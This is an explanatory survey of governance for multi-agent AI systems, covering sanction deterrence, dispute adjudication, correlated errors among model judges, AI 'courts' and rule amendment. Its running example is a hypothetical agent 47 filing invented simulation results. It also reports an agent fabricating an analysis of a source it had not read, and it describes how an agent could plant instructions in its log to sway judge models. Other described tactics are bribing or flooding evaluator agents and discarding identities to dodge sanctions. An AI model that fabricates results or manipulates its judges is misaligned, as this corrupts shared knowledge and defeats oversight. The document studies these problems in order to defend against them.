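Suppose an agent gains $g$ in each round in which it breaks a rule, and a sanction costs it $s$. Let $p$ be the probability that the authority sanctions it if it breaks the rule, and $q$ the probability that the authority sanctions it by mistake if it complies. A rule-breaker can expect to gain $g - ps$ per round, and a compliant agent can expect to lose $qs$. Complying pays better if

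$$-qs > g - ps, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad (p-q)s > g$$

Pierucci and colleagues use a version of this condition without $q$, in which the expected sanction must be at least as large as the gain from collusion. But honest agents also risk punishment, which weakens the incentive to be honest. A free-rider in the public goods game gains 12 tokens per round, so the table uses $g = 12$. It shows how large the sanction must be at different levels of accuracy, and how much a compliant agent then loses on average to wrongful sanctions.

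| Chance of a sanction after a breach | Chance of a sanction despite complying | Sanction must exceed | Compliant agent's average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 30 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 60 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 15 | 1.5 |

In the third row, the sanction deters breaches, but compliant agents lose more from mistaken sanctions than a rule-breaker gains from a breach, so many of them would do better to leave. If compliant agents are as likely to be sanctioned as rule-breakers, no sanction deters anyone.

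Requiring more evidence can protect honest agents even when it doesn't improve deterrence. Suppose the library re-runs a tenth of all entries, with failure rates of 95% for false entries and 5% for honest ones, as before. If one failed re-run leads to a sanction, $p$ is 9.5% and $q$ is 0.5%. If the library requires two failed re-runs with independent errors, $p$ falls to 9.025% and $q$ to 0.025%. In both cases $p - q$ is nine percentage points, so the sanction has to be about 11 times the gain, but requiring two failures means honest agents are sanctioned one-twentieth as often.

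Whitewashing also limits how much a sanction can achieve. If a new identity costs $c$, counting any deposit and good standing that the agent loses with the old one, the effective sanction cannot exceed $c$, and the condition becomes

$$(p-q)\min(s,c) > g$$

With $p = 0.5$, $q = 0.1$ and $g = 12$, a new identity must therefore cost more than 30 as well. If it costs 20, cheating is still profitable, because a fine of 1,000 deters no better than a fine of 20.

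In the Cournot market, where firms could not change their names, the sanctions were large compared with the gain from collusion. Firms that fully divide the market each earn about $356 more per round than they would under competition. The lowest fine is 35% of $1,800, or $630, which cancels the gain if a colluding firm is fined in more than 56% of rounds. At the highest rate, fining it in about 20% of rounds would be enough.

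Wrongful sanctions may be hard to avoid when a detector relies on market concentration, because concentration depends on both firms. Pierucci and colleagues set their detector to raise few false alarms, even if it missed some early collusion. But if firm 2 gives up product A for its own reasons, firm 1 becomes the only supplier of A without having changed anything, and the detector may still open a case against firm 1.

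### What an AI agent can lose

Most punishments for people take away money, freedom or reputation. An authority cannot jail an agent, but it can withdraw things the agent needs for its work. The table shows four ways to do this in the library, and what each achieves if the agent ignores it.

| Sanction | In the library | If the agent's behaviour stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Lost access | Agent 47 cannot use the cluster or file entries for a week | It files no false entries that week |
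| Slower service | Its simulations go to the back of the queue | It may file fewer entries, but invented ones need no simulation |
| Narrower authority | It can file entries only after another agent has re-run them | Most of its false entries no longer reach other agents |
| Forfeited deposit | Its operator loses cluster time that it had pledged at registration | It goes on filing false entries until the deposit is gone |

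The right sanction depends on how the breach works. Slowing agent 47's simulations would make sense if it were overusing the cluster, but it does nothing to stop the agent from inventing results and could even make honest simulation less attractive.

Narrowing an agent's authority interrupts honest work least. Agent 47 can keep producing results, which other agents can use once somebody has checked them. But checking every entry takes cluster time, so the library could not restrict many agents this way at once. Taking an agent's deposit is easy, and the library can give the forfeited cluster time to other members, whereas punishment in the public goods game destroys tokens.

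### Agents that do not mind being punished

It is unclear whether sanctions influence what an AI agent does next. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents whose decisions nobody can interpret and that operate at unprecedented speed and scale. Fines and prison deter people partly because people value money and freedom, and an AI agent may not value either.

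*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem as a broken feedback loop. An adult who pays a fine remembers it and behaves differently. A child may not face legal consequences directly, but a parent can supervise and correct what the child does. A company acts through employees who can lose their jobs. When an AI agent breaks the law, a responsible person faces the consequences later, but the agent acts too fast for that person to supervise every act. Blycha and colleagues conclude that a sanction after the event has "no demonstrated effect" on the agent's next act.

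The Cournot experiment is some evidence against this, at least for agents with the right instructions. The firms had instructions to maximise profit, and the fines reduced it, so they did not need to care about money for its own sake. They also read about their penalties before every decision. An agent whose instructions mention only the number of entries it files, or that never sees a record of its penalties, may not change its behaviour when fined. Teo's agents did not contribute more when others could punish them, so a deduction alone may not be enough.

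A sanction can also be useful without deterring anyone. If agent 47 files five false entries a day, suspending it for a week prevents 35 of them, even if the agent is indifferent to being suspended. The suspension fails if another copy of the agent takes over the work, because the false entries then continue. Its effect also ends after the week, whereas an agent that has learned to comply may keep complying.

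Sanctions can also fall on the operator. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was effectively a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. An operator does value money, and it can rewrite an agent's instructions, change its model or switch it off. In the library, a company that loses cluster time for every false entry has a reason to correct its agents, even if the agents themselves have no reason to change.

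But the operator needs time to find out what went wrong, and a fast agent can do a lot of damage in the meantime. An operator may also accept occasional fines if its agents earn more from false entries than it loses. The deterrence condition then applies to the operator, and $g$ is the total gain of all its agents. It may work best for the library to restrict the agent immediately and charge the operator after examining the evidence.

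### Starting small and leaving a way back

The deterrence condition seems to favour one large penalty over Ostrom's graduated sanctions. If the first breach leads only to a warning, an agent can break the rule once without penalty. But graduated sanctions have the advantage of separating occasional mistakes from habitual cheating.

Suppose the authority mistakenly convicts an honest agent in 10% of rounds and correctly convicts a persistent cheat in 50%. If it expels agents after one conviction, an honest agent has a 65% chance of being expelled within ten rounds. If it waits until the fourth conviction, that chance falls to 1.3%, while 83% of persistent cheats are still expelled. Pitt and colleagues saw the same effect in their simulation. But the calculation assumes that each mistake is independent. An honest agent whose software always produces slightly different results would fail re-runs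 repeatedly and soon face expulsion.

Designers also have to decide how agents regain good standing. An agent near the top of the scale of sanctions has little to gain from reform if its bad record never fades, but if the record fades quickly, an agent can commit a breach, accept the warning, wait for it to lapse and start again. In one run of the Cournot market, firms under review in round 5 could expect the review to end in round 11. If a first breach brought only a warning, a firm that waited six rounds after each breach could collude in one round out of seven without ever paying a fine. Pierucci and colleagues recommend testing governance graphs for cycles like this, in which an agent can keep breaking the rules and lose nothing.

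A warning or suspension ends after a set period, whereas a fined firm must earn credits toward relief by completing rounds without violations. These credits gradually expire, and the controller withholds relief while one firm still dominates a product.

Blycha and colleagues propose that agents report any breach they see. Once the system had verified the breach, every agent that deals with the offender would narrow the offender's standing in proportion to the breach, and restore it only after the offender had put things right. In the library, other agents might stop relying on agent 47's unchecked entries until it had withdrawn the false entry and returned the cluster time that entry had earned.

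The model for such sanctions is an episode the anthropologist Colin Turnbull recorded among the BaMbuti, who hunt in the Ituri forest in Central Africa. A hunter named Cephu secretly placed his net in front of the others' nets, so that animals ran into his first. The band took back the meat. For several hours nobody would speak to him, and a young man of lower standing refused him a chair. Later that night Cephu joined in the singing, and the band treated him as a member again. Critics say Turnbull idealised the BaMbuti. A band of people who depend on each other for food also differs greatly from a network of software agents.

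The proposal lies between peer punishment and a common authority. Individual agents carry out the sanction, but only after a shared system has verified the breach, which protects the accused from a rival acting alone. Blycha and colleagues want to use simulation to find out whether a duty to report would catch more breaches, how many reports would be false or collusive, and whether disapproval from lower-ranking agents would change how an agent that directs others behaves. They have not yet reported any results.

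In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that agent societies need institutions that make sanctions interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible, rather than simply more punishment. The governance graph in the Cournot market did well on three of these criteria. Its notices explained the penalties, the fines rose in steps with repeated violations, and firms could recover. Legitimacy is harder to claim, because the firms had not agreed to the rules and could not contest a case.

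The position paper also warns of punishment cascades, in which enforcement spreads or escalates until it does damage of its own. Shared reputations could cause one in the library. If agents avoid agent 47 because others already do, a single false accusation could shut it out entirely. Narrowing its standing only after verifying the accusation reduces this risk, but an agent could still pass the accusation on after the library has dismissed it. The authority would therefore have to publish acquittals as well as convictions, and check that agents regain access when their sanctions end.

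### The cost of too much enforcement

Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to measure the downsides of enforcement. They simulated groups of five to ten scripted agents, some honest and others opportunistic, deceptive or hostile. The program estimated the probability that each interaction was harmful, and they defined the system's toxicity as the average of this probability across all accepted interactions. The authority could tax interactions, audit them at random, lower agents' reputations, confiscate their deposits or freeze an agent whose record was too toxic.

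Strict enforcement reduced total welfare by more than 40% without making the system safer. In the strict scenario, the authority taxed interactions at 10%, audited a quarter of them and froze agents at half the toxicity level used in a milder scenario. However, the strict scenario also included a hostile agent and larger harms, neither of which was in the baseline without enforcement. Comparing the two directly would therefore mix the welfare lost to enforcement with the welfare lost to worse agents.

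Another set of runs varied only the share of the expected harm that agents had to pay for. As this share rose to 100%, total welfare fell from 262 to −67, while toxicity stayed the same. This is a clear case of Kolt's worry, because the scripted agents could not respond to the charge by behaving better. In companion experiments that added adaptive mechanisms, similar charges reduced toxicity and increased welfare.

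Part of the collapse may also come from how the simulation counts harm. Without the charge, harm to outsiders doesn't reduce the agents' payoffs. With the full charge, each of the two parties to an interaction is charged for all of the harm. Under the baseline payoffs, for example, the parties to an interaction with a 60% chance of being beneficial share an expected surplus of 0.8 and cause expected harm of 0.8. If both are charged in full, their combined payoff is −0.8, even though the benefit and the harm cancel out. An authority that wants to charge agents for the harm a breach causes should therefore divide the charge between them.

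Freezes achieved low toxicity with moderate welfare when the threshold was set well, but a threshold that was too strict sharply reduced the system's value. The right threshold depends on the agents, so an authority would have to look for it again as the membership changed.

A severe sanction can even cause the harm the rule was meant to prevent. If the controller suspends one of the two firms in the Cournot market, the other becomes a monopolist in both products. To maximise its profit, it would make 55 units of one and 45 of the other, and buyers would pay $72.50 and $77.50 instead of the competitive $63.33. Suspending agent 47 could have a similar effect if it were the only agent studying a certain group of lithium compounds. If 95 of every 100 entries it files are sound, the library loses 95 good results for every five false ones the suspension prevents. Re-running its entries before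 publication would keep most of the good results, as long as the re-runs cost less than the results are worth.

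## Settling disputes between agents

The governance graph in the Cournot experiment goes directly from evidence to penalty, and an accused firm has no chance to object. Agent 47 may have a good objection, such as that it used another version of the simulation software or that the rule against invented results doesn't cover what it did. Adjudication means deciding by a set procedure whether an agent broke a rule and what the consequence should be. The procedure must do different things depending on what the agents disagree about.

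Agents sometimes disagree about whether an act happened. For example, Agent 47 says it ran the simulation, and the monitor says it did not. Good records can settle many of these cases without a judge. In an example from *The Agent Economy*, one agent hires another to do a computation and deposits the payment in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain. The hired agent submits a cryptographic proof that it finished the job, and the program checks the proof and releases the money.

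In other cases, the agents agree on what was done but disagree about whether a rule covers it. Suppose agent 47 simulated a compound at nine temperatures and used the trend to estimate the value at a tenth temperature. Its log records this accurately, but the agents could still disagree about whether an estimate counts as a result that agent 47 obtained itself. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft protocol for disputes between agents, similarly notes that in commerce, proving an agent took certain steps does not prove that those steps fulfilled the contract. According to *ADRP*, about 40% of cases at Kleros, an online arbitration service, are of this kind, though the figure comes from a company promoting its own dispute protocol.

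*Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Kleros case that depended entirely on the wording of a bounty. In an early test of the service, people submitted pictures of dogs to a list, and Kleros offered a bounty for getting a picture that clearly showed a cat onto the list. A user, Ricky, submitted a picture of a white cat in snow, photographed at an angle. Nobody challenged it, so it entered the list and he claimed the bounty. The animal was unmistakably a cat, but Kleros argued that the picture did not show it clearly enough, and the jurors agreed. Kleros was a party to a case decided by jurors on its own platform, which no court should allow if it wants losers to accept its rulings.

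Agents can also have conflicting claims even when none of them has broken a rule. Two agents may hold valid reservations for the same hour on the cluster, or file different values for the same compound because they used different, equally accepted approximations. A panel that can only convict or acquit can't settle these disputes. It needs the power to split the hour, or to keep both values and attach to each the settings used to calculate it.

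### From complaint to appeal

Each operator is likely to insist that its own agent acted correctly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends that organisations agree on a way to resolve disputes before their agents start to interact. In the library, the case against agent 47 might go as follows:

1. The monitor files a complaint that names the entry, the rule and the two failed re-runs. It puts down a deposit of two hours of cluster time.
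2. The library notifies agent 47 and its operator, and marks the entry as disputed. Agent 47 has six hours to reply.
3. Both sides submit evidence and see what the other has submitted. Agent 47 names its software version, and an agent from a third operator repeats the simulation with that version.
4. Three agents decide the case. None of them shares an operator with either side. They vote without seeing each other's votes, then publish their reasons.
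5. If agent 47 invented the result, the library deletes the entry, takes back the cluster time it earned and imposes the penalty. If the software versions merely differ, the entry stays, with a note, and agent 47 loses nothing.
6. The losing side can appeal once, to a panel with none of the original members.

Designs for commerce between agents use shorter procedures. AP2, a payment protocol, can prove that a user authorised a purchase but, according to *Quantifying Trust* (2026), does not itself define how to resolve disputes. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), the hired agent puts up a stake, and the work counts as successful unless the client objects within a set period and posts a matching bond. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. An error found after the deadline still lowers the hired agent's reputation.

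The *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) treats the seller's own order system as the authoritative record of whether the seller delivered, and makes an arbiter optional. This is quick, but in the library it would mean deciding the case against agent 47 on the basis of that agent's own log.

### Deliberative Curation

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) sets out a much fuller procedure for a shared knowledge base that resembles the library. Each entry is proposed, under review, active, disputed, superseded or retracted. A program called the orchestrator changes every entry's state but has no vote.

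Agents can review whatever they choose once they have built up a record. The protocol notifies agents that subscribe to a topic, but reviewers don't have to be subscribers. Only the most trusted agents can file disputes or sit on dispute panels.

Most entries should never need a vote, because an entry becomes active if nobody objects within, for instance, three hours, or six for a sensitive topic. If an agent objects, reviewers can discuss the entry and then vote for it, vote against it or abstain, giving a reason from a fixed list. They cannot see each other's votes until voting ends. If the result is unclear, an arbiter rules on whether the process was fair, not on whether the entry is true. If an agent contests that ruling, the entry is frozen until a human administrator reviews it.

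Votes carry different weights. The protocol calculates an agent's local reputation $r$, its voting weight $w$ and the total vote $V$ as

$$r = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad w = \gamma r + (1-\gamma)t, \qquad V = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ start at 1. An accepted entry or a vote that matched the final decision adds to $\alpha$. A rejected entry or a losing vote adds to $\beta$. An agent with 17 good outcomes and one bad one has a reputation of 18/20, or 0.9. The score $t$ reflects how much other trusted agents trust this one, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between reputation and $t$. In Johnson's formula, the values of $t$ add up to 1 across all agents, so among 100 agents they average 0.01 and have little effect unless the designer rescales them.

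Each vote $v_i$ is +1, 0 or −1. In Johnson's simulation, an entry is accepted if its weighted votes total at least 0.6. If two reviewers with a weight of 0.9 support an entry and three with a weight of 0.3 oppose it, the total is 0.9, so the entry is accepted even though most of the reviewers oppose it.

This system rewards agreement with the outcome, so an agent that is right when the majority is wrong loses influence. It can regain some if a later dispute overturns the decision. Johnson argues that honest agents will gain weight over time but admits the argument is circular, because it assumes they already hold most of the weight.

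A dispute over an active entry goes to reviewers who did not take part in the original decision. More reviewers have to vote than in that decision, and retraction needs a larger margin than acceptance did. Any agent, even a newcomer, can file an urgent report about illegal or immediately harmful material, and the protocol can hide the entry until reviewers have decided. In ordinary disputes, though, a newcomer that has built on a false entry must persuade a trusted agent to complain on its behalf.

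Johnson also wants to treat a broken agent differently from a hostile one. Random errors suggest a malfunction, and errors that consistently favour bad entries over good ones suggest an attack. A broken agent goes into quarantine, which lowers its voting weight and sends its entries to the back of the queue but doesn't count as an offence. If nobody repairs it in time, it faces the ordinary sanctions: warnings, limits on how much it can do, suspension and finally a ban. The two cases are easy to confuse, because a bug that doubles every value produces consistent errors and an attacker can add random mistakes to look broken.

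Many agents keep no memory between sessions, so a warning may not change how they behave. The protocol therefore enforces sanctions through access controls, which work whether or not the agent remembers its offence. Agents and operators can look up an agent's status, and cannot claim they didn't know it. For more serious sanctions, the protocol also notifies the operator, who can pause and repair the agent.

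### What the simulation tested

Johnson simulated 100 scripted agents that judged 1,000 entries, half of them good. Under moderate adversity, 40% of the agents were honest and 10% were malicious. Under high adversity, 25% were honest and 20% were malicious. In both cases, the rest were lazy, broken or opportunistic, or copied others. The table gives the percentage of accepted entries that were good, averaged over 30 runs.

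| Procedure | Moderate adversity | High adversity |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 50.9 | 43.0 |
| One reputable agent decides | 69.0 | 62.1 |
| Simple majority vote | 79.1 | 74.0 |
| Full protocol | 82.6 | 80.7 |
| Weighted vote without discussion | 82.5 | 80.3 |
| Full protocol without hidden votes | 74.4 | 72.1 |
| Full protocol without reputation weights | 79.4 | 73.8 |

Hiding the votes made the biggest difference. This was partly due to the set-up, in which a tenth of the agents were told to copy the most reputable voter, but hidden votes are also the easiest part of the protocol to adopt. Discussion added almost nothing. However, the simulation modeled it only as a boost to the accuracy of the agents that took part, so it cannot show what effect real arguments between language models would have.

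The simulation left out the fast track and arbitration. No agent reached the limit on disputes or committed enough violations to trigger a sanction. Yet Johnson reports that 3.3% of honest and broken agents received wrongful sanctions under moderate adversity, and gives the same figure for runs with sanctions switched off. These statements are hard to reconcile, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the protocol would punish innocent agents.

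Johnson also replayed 202,315 human ratings from Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X. The protocol agreed with the programme's decisions 98.9% of the time, compared with 99.1% for a simple majority. It did better than the majority on notes with at most 15 ratings and worse on those with more than 200. Reputation weights seem to help most when there are few judges, as on a panel of three.

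### Judges that make the same mistakes

Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time. If they err independently, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}0.8^k\,0.2^{5-k} = 0.942$$

Consider a panel of five judges that decides disputes by majority vote, where each judge is right 80% of the time. If the judges always err together, as five copies of one model might, the majority is also right 80% of the time and four of the judges add nothing. If they share a single judgment in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half, the majority is right 87% of the time.

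A common way to measure this loss is to ask how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Five judges that share half their judgments have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ and are worth about 1.7 independent judges. A panel of any size is worth at most $1/\rho$ independent judges.

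In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation among models from seven families on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check product labels for online shops.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
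|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*, several model families | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. The panel scored 72.0% overall, barely above its best member's 71.8%, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. The test counted an answer as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it, so some of the judges' errors on ambiguous sentences may be reasonable readings.

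Choosing judges from different companies may not be enough to make their errors independent. The three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were each right 91–93% of the time but made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different providers as between models from one provider. Variety did help in the *SynthAVE* panel, where the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

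More independence doesn't guarantee better verdicts either. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But its majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% that the three leading models from different companies achieved on their own. The library should therefore test possible panels on old cases with known answers, as Hossain and colleagues recommend. It could also vary the evidence, since two simulation programs that use different approximations are less likely to fail together than two models reading the same log.

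### Biased and manipulated judges

A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. It matters that they all ranked the same answer, because *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that a simple comparison can confuse bias with a real difference in quality. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so taking agent 47's name off its defence would probably not stop a judge running on the same model from finding it persuasive.

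The evidence is mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own text in an earlier study's data, and its title suggests that models like one another's writing in general. A shared preference would cause less trouble between two agents, but it could put a human scientist at a disadvantage in a dispute with agent 47.

The parties can also manipulate judges through the evidence. Agent 47 could hide an instruction in its log telling any model that reads it to rule for Agent 47. Johnson regards this as a fundamental limit of the protocol, which can filter what reviewers read but cannot make them immune to such instructions. The library could use ordinary software to extract the settings and results from each log and show the panel only those. This may keep planted instructions from the panel, but the panel may also miss a good explanation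 in the free text.

In some agent markets, an evaluator agent decides whether work is good enough to release the payment. *SoK* (2026), a security review of agent commerce, describes sellers that bribe the evaluator, run the evaluator themselves, or fill the pool of evaluators with their own identities. Drawing judges at random after a complaint arrives makes bribery harder, but only if each operator counts once in the pool.

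### Courts for agents

Kleros is based on random selection and takes its name from the Greek word for drawing lots. Chaffer and colleagues use it as the model for the adjudication layer of their proposed distributed legal infrastructure. This set of shared systems would also cover identity, machine-readable rules, markets and the transfer of records between platforms. The network in which agents act would also hold the evidence and carry out the rulings.

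To settle disputes quickly, they draw on a three-tier arrangement from researchers at Google DeepMind. Overseer agents watch for violations as they happen. Automatic measures can then pause a transaction or quarantine an agent while preserving the evidence. Human experts decide only cases that are new, serious or morally difficult. In the library, software would mark agent 47's entry as disputed within seconds, and a person would hear the case only if the panel could not apply an earlier ruling.

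Chaffer and colleagues suggest using rotating committees of agents as judges, chosen for high "intelligence" scores and a record of compliance. Misconduct would lower an agent's score, which would reduce its chances of winning work or joining a committee. Choosing judges by score fits badly with drawing lots. It may also fill the committees with leading models, which were the most accurate judges in tests by Hossain and colleagues but also the most likely to be wrong on the same cases. Chaffer and colleagues report no test of their design.

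Several companies already offer something they call a court. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) reports that a consortium launched an open standard on 10 July to combine agreements, escrow and dispute resolution. Heurist's *internetcourt* (2026), a software listing from March that showed four installations, describes an earlier version on a test network. If two agents disagreed, an AI jury ruled for one of them or returned "undetermined".

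According to Unchained's *How GenLayer Is Building a Court System for Disputes Between AI Agents*, GenLayer can escalate a case to as many as 1,500 AI validators and reach a verdict in minutes. If their errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, all 1,500 would be equivalent to about 2.6 independent validators. GenLayer's validators may be more varied than Kohli's judges, but their number alone is weak evidence of accuracy.

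EigenCloud's *MoltCourt* describes a courtroom that one employee built in a week, where agents debate and an AI jury scores them. The courtroom runs on secure hardware that can prove which code produced the verdict. This protects the losing agent against tampering, but a jury that hasn't been tampered with can still get the case wrong. EigenCloud gives no figures on how often its juries are right.

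Agents have made similar proposals themselves. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces a February post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which an agent announced a "complete legal system" with arbitrators who put up collateral. Among established institutions, the American Arbitration Association's international centre has released an "AI Arbitrator" function, according to Law360's *2026 Intl Arbitration Trends*. None of this is independent evidence that an AI court decides disputes between agents correctly.

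### Complaints, appeals and precedent

A cheap procedure invites complaints that serve only to harass a rival. Suppose a successful complainant gets its deposit back with a reward $g$, and an unsuccessful one loses its deposit $b$. The complainant wins with probability $p$, and it gains $h$ merely because its rival is under investigation. The deposit deters the complaint if

$$b > \frac{pg+h}{1-p}$$

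Suppose the reward is two hours of cluster time and the complainant has a 5% chance of winning it. If the investigation alone is worth three hours to the complainant, a two-hour deposit won't deter the complaint, and the library would have to demand about 3.3 hours. But an honest monitor with an even chance of winning would then lose 0.65 hours on average and might stay silent.

The library can do better by reducing what the complainant gains from the investigation. If the disputed entry stays visible with a warning and agent 47 keeps its cluster time until the ruling, a rival may gain only half an hour from the investigation. A deposit of 40 minutes is then enough to deter the rival, and small enough for the honest monitor to complain. Johnson's protocol uses reputation instead of a deposit, which helps agents with little cluster time, but an operator that plans to discard the identity loses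 nothing.

Appeals correct mistakes only if the second panel can see something the first missed. An appeal should therefore use different judges and, where possible, a new test. Appeals can also free the guilty, as happened in the simulation by Pitt and colleagues.

If panels publish their reasons, agents using the library can avoid arguing the same point twice. For example, once a panel has ruled that an estimate from a trend is not a result, other agents know to label their estimates. Chaffer and colleagues list stability, predictable treatment of new cases and room for the rules to evolve among the conditions for the rule of law. But panels that follow a mistaken precedent repeat its error in every later case, and cheats can learn from a precise one exactly what they can get away with. Panels could treat earlier rulings as binding unless a party shows that the facts differ or that the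 earlier ruling led to a bad result.

Some disputes expose a fault in the rule. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) gives an invented example in which an agent holds back a payment of €340,000 and a panel of three people has 72 hours to settle the dispute. They find that the agent applied the written rule correctly, so they refine the rule instead of punishing the agent. The library would have to decide whether its panels may refine rules themselves or must refer the matter to whoever can amend the rules.

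### Human judges

People are slower than models, but their mistakes are probably less alike. On Kohli's three tests, the human annotators together were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models. A person is also less likely to obey an instruction hidden in a log.

In *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026), a human or an explicit governance process makes the final decision about what agents jointly remember. Agents keep private notes for their own roles, and somebody has to examine the evidence and approve a note before it becomes shared memory. A correction replaces the old version without erasing it, so later readers can see what was wrong and who decided.

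Cuadros and colleagues describe one running system in which the operator had approved eight principles and ten of twelve event records. Before these controls existed, three plausible but false entries had stayed in memory until an audit. Even with the controls in place, an agent made up an analysis of a source it had not read. The operator recorded the incident and approved a new principle that agents should abstain rather than invent. These observations come from a single system with no comparison group, so they can't show that human approval works better than automatic checks. Cuadros and colleagues also warn that a human arbiter can be biased, become a bottleneck or lack the expertise to judge.

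Whether people become a bottleneck depends on how many cases reach them. Suppose agents file 1,000 entries a day, 20 of them false, and the library re-runs a tenth of all entries. With the error rates used earlier, about seven re-runs a day fail. If each failure leads to a one-hour hearing, one person can decide them all. At 100,000 entries a day and the same rates, the library would need 85 people working eight hours each. If it held a hearing only after a second, independent re-run also failed, it would need 26.

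If a person rules on agent 47's entry the next morning, hundreds of simulations may already depend on it. More staff would not make each hearing faster. If the entry carries a warning, other agents can wait or use another value. If the person finds the entry false, agents can use a record of which results rely on it to see what to repeat.

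## Rules that the agents can change

When a panel decides whether agent 47's estimate from a trend counts as a result the agent obtained itself, it settles that case but leaves the rule as vague as before. In most systems only the developers can rewrite the rule, and they have to notice the problem first.

The agents that use the library are likely to notice problems with a rule sooner than developers do. If an agent builds on an unlabelled estimate and gets a wrong prediction, it has found a gap in the rule that developers may not hear about for weeks. Rules can also become outdated. If each entry earns enough cluster time for one simulation, and new software then cuts the time a simulation needs to a tenth, the reward becomes ten times too high, and agents do best by filing as many trivial entries as they can.

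An amendment can also remove the incentive for many related exploits at once. For example, if an entry earned cluster time only after another operator's agent had reproduced it, an invented result would earn nothing, however well the log was forged. Ruan (2026) argues in *Governance by Design* that without a constitution, a society of agents responds to each incident only with another patch.

The argument so far supports letting agents report bad rules, which they could do without a vote. Agents that profit from a bad rule also notice it early, but they have good reason to keep quiet. The case for giving agents a vote therefore depends on whether voting would change rules faster and make agents more likely to follow them. Ruan and Zhang cite work by Ostrom and others in which people obeyed rules they had made themselves more than identical rules imposed on them. Whether AI agents do the same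 is an open question. Ruan and Zhang's planned experiment may not answer it, because it compares rules that software enforces with rules that appear only in prompts, so any difference in compliance could come from the enforcement.

### From proposal to repeal

Suppose an agent wants the library to treat estimates separately. The amendment might go through these steps:

1. **Proposal.** The agent submits the exact text: "Agents must label values estimated from a trend, and these entries earn a tenth of the usual cluster time." Five agents from at least three operators have to sponsor it.
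2. **Discussion.** For three days, any member can object or offer another version. One agent points out that most simulation programs do some estimating internally, so the sponsors limit the rule to estimates made after a simulation ends.
3. **Trial.** The library applies the new text to last month's entries and reports how many would have earned less. Because old entries can't show how agents would adapt, it also tries the rule on one class of compounds for two weeks.
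4. **Vote.** The amendment needs two-thirds of the members. Nobody sees the votes until voting closes.
5. **Entry into force.** The rule takes effect a week later and covers only entries filed from then on. The rulebook gets a new version number.
6. **Review.** After two months, monitors check whether agents label their estimates and whether fewer wrong predictions follow.
7. **Repeal.** The members can repeal the rule by the same vote. Otherwise it lapses after six months unless they renew it.

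Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) already use some of these steps. Their members vote on proposals, and programs on a blockchain carry out the ones that pass. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) describes quorums, minimum leads of yes votes over no votes, and timelocks, which delay when an approved proposal takes effect.

It matters whether the threshold is a share of the votes cast or of all members. Suppose the library required two-thirds of the votes cast, with a quorum of 60 agents. If only 60 voted, a company with 40 agents could pass an amendment against 20 opponents. Requiring two-thirds of all 100 members would raise the number of votes needed to 67, but then not voting would have the same effect as voting against.

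### Four designs

AgentCity, a blockchain system that Ruan and Zhang propose, has three layers of rules. People write the foundational rules, which set the economy's purpose and hard limits, and the procedural rules, which govern how agents legislate. Agents write only the operational rules, which divide work into tasks and set budgets, deadlines and quality thresholds. In the library, agents could decide which compounds to study and how much cluster time each project gets, but they could not change the penalties for false entries or the way they vote. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that they claim self-government only for legislating tasks, not for reforming institutions.

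In AgentCity, any working agent can make a proposal if it finds five sponsors. After up to three rounds of debate, each agent ranks all the proposals, and the one that wins the most head-to-head comparisons passes if at least 60% of the agents took part. Software then rejects it if it breaks a budget limit or another foundational rule. AgentCity separates powers so that agents legislate, software executes the rules, and people judge breaches and can amend the constitution. So far, Ruan and Zhang have completed only pilot runs with five agents and mock contracts.

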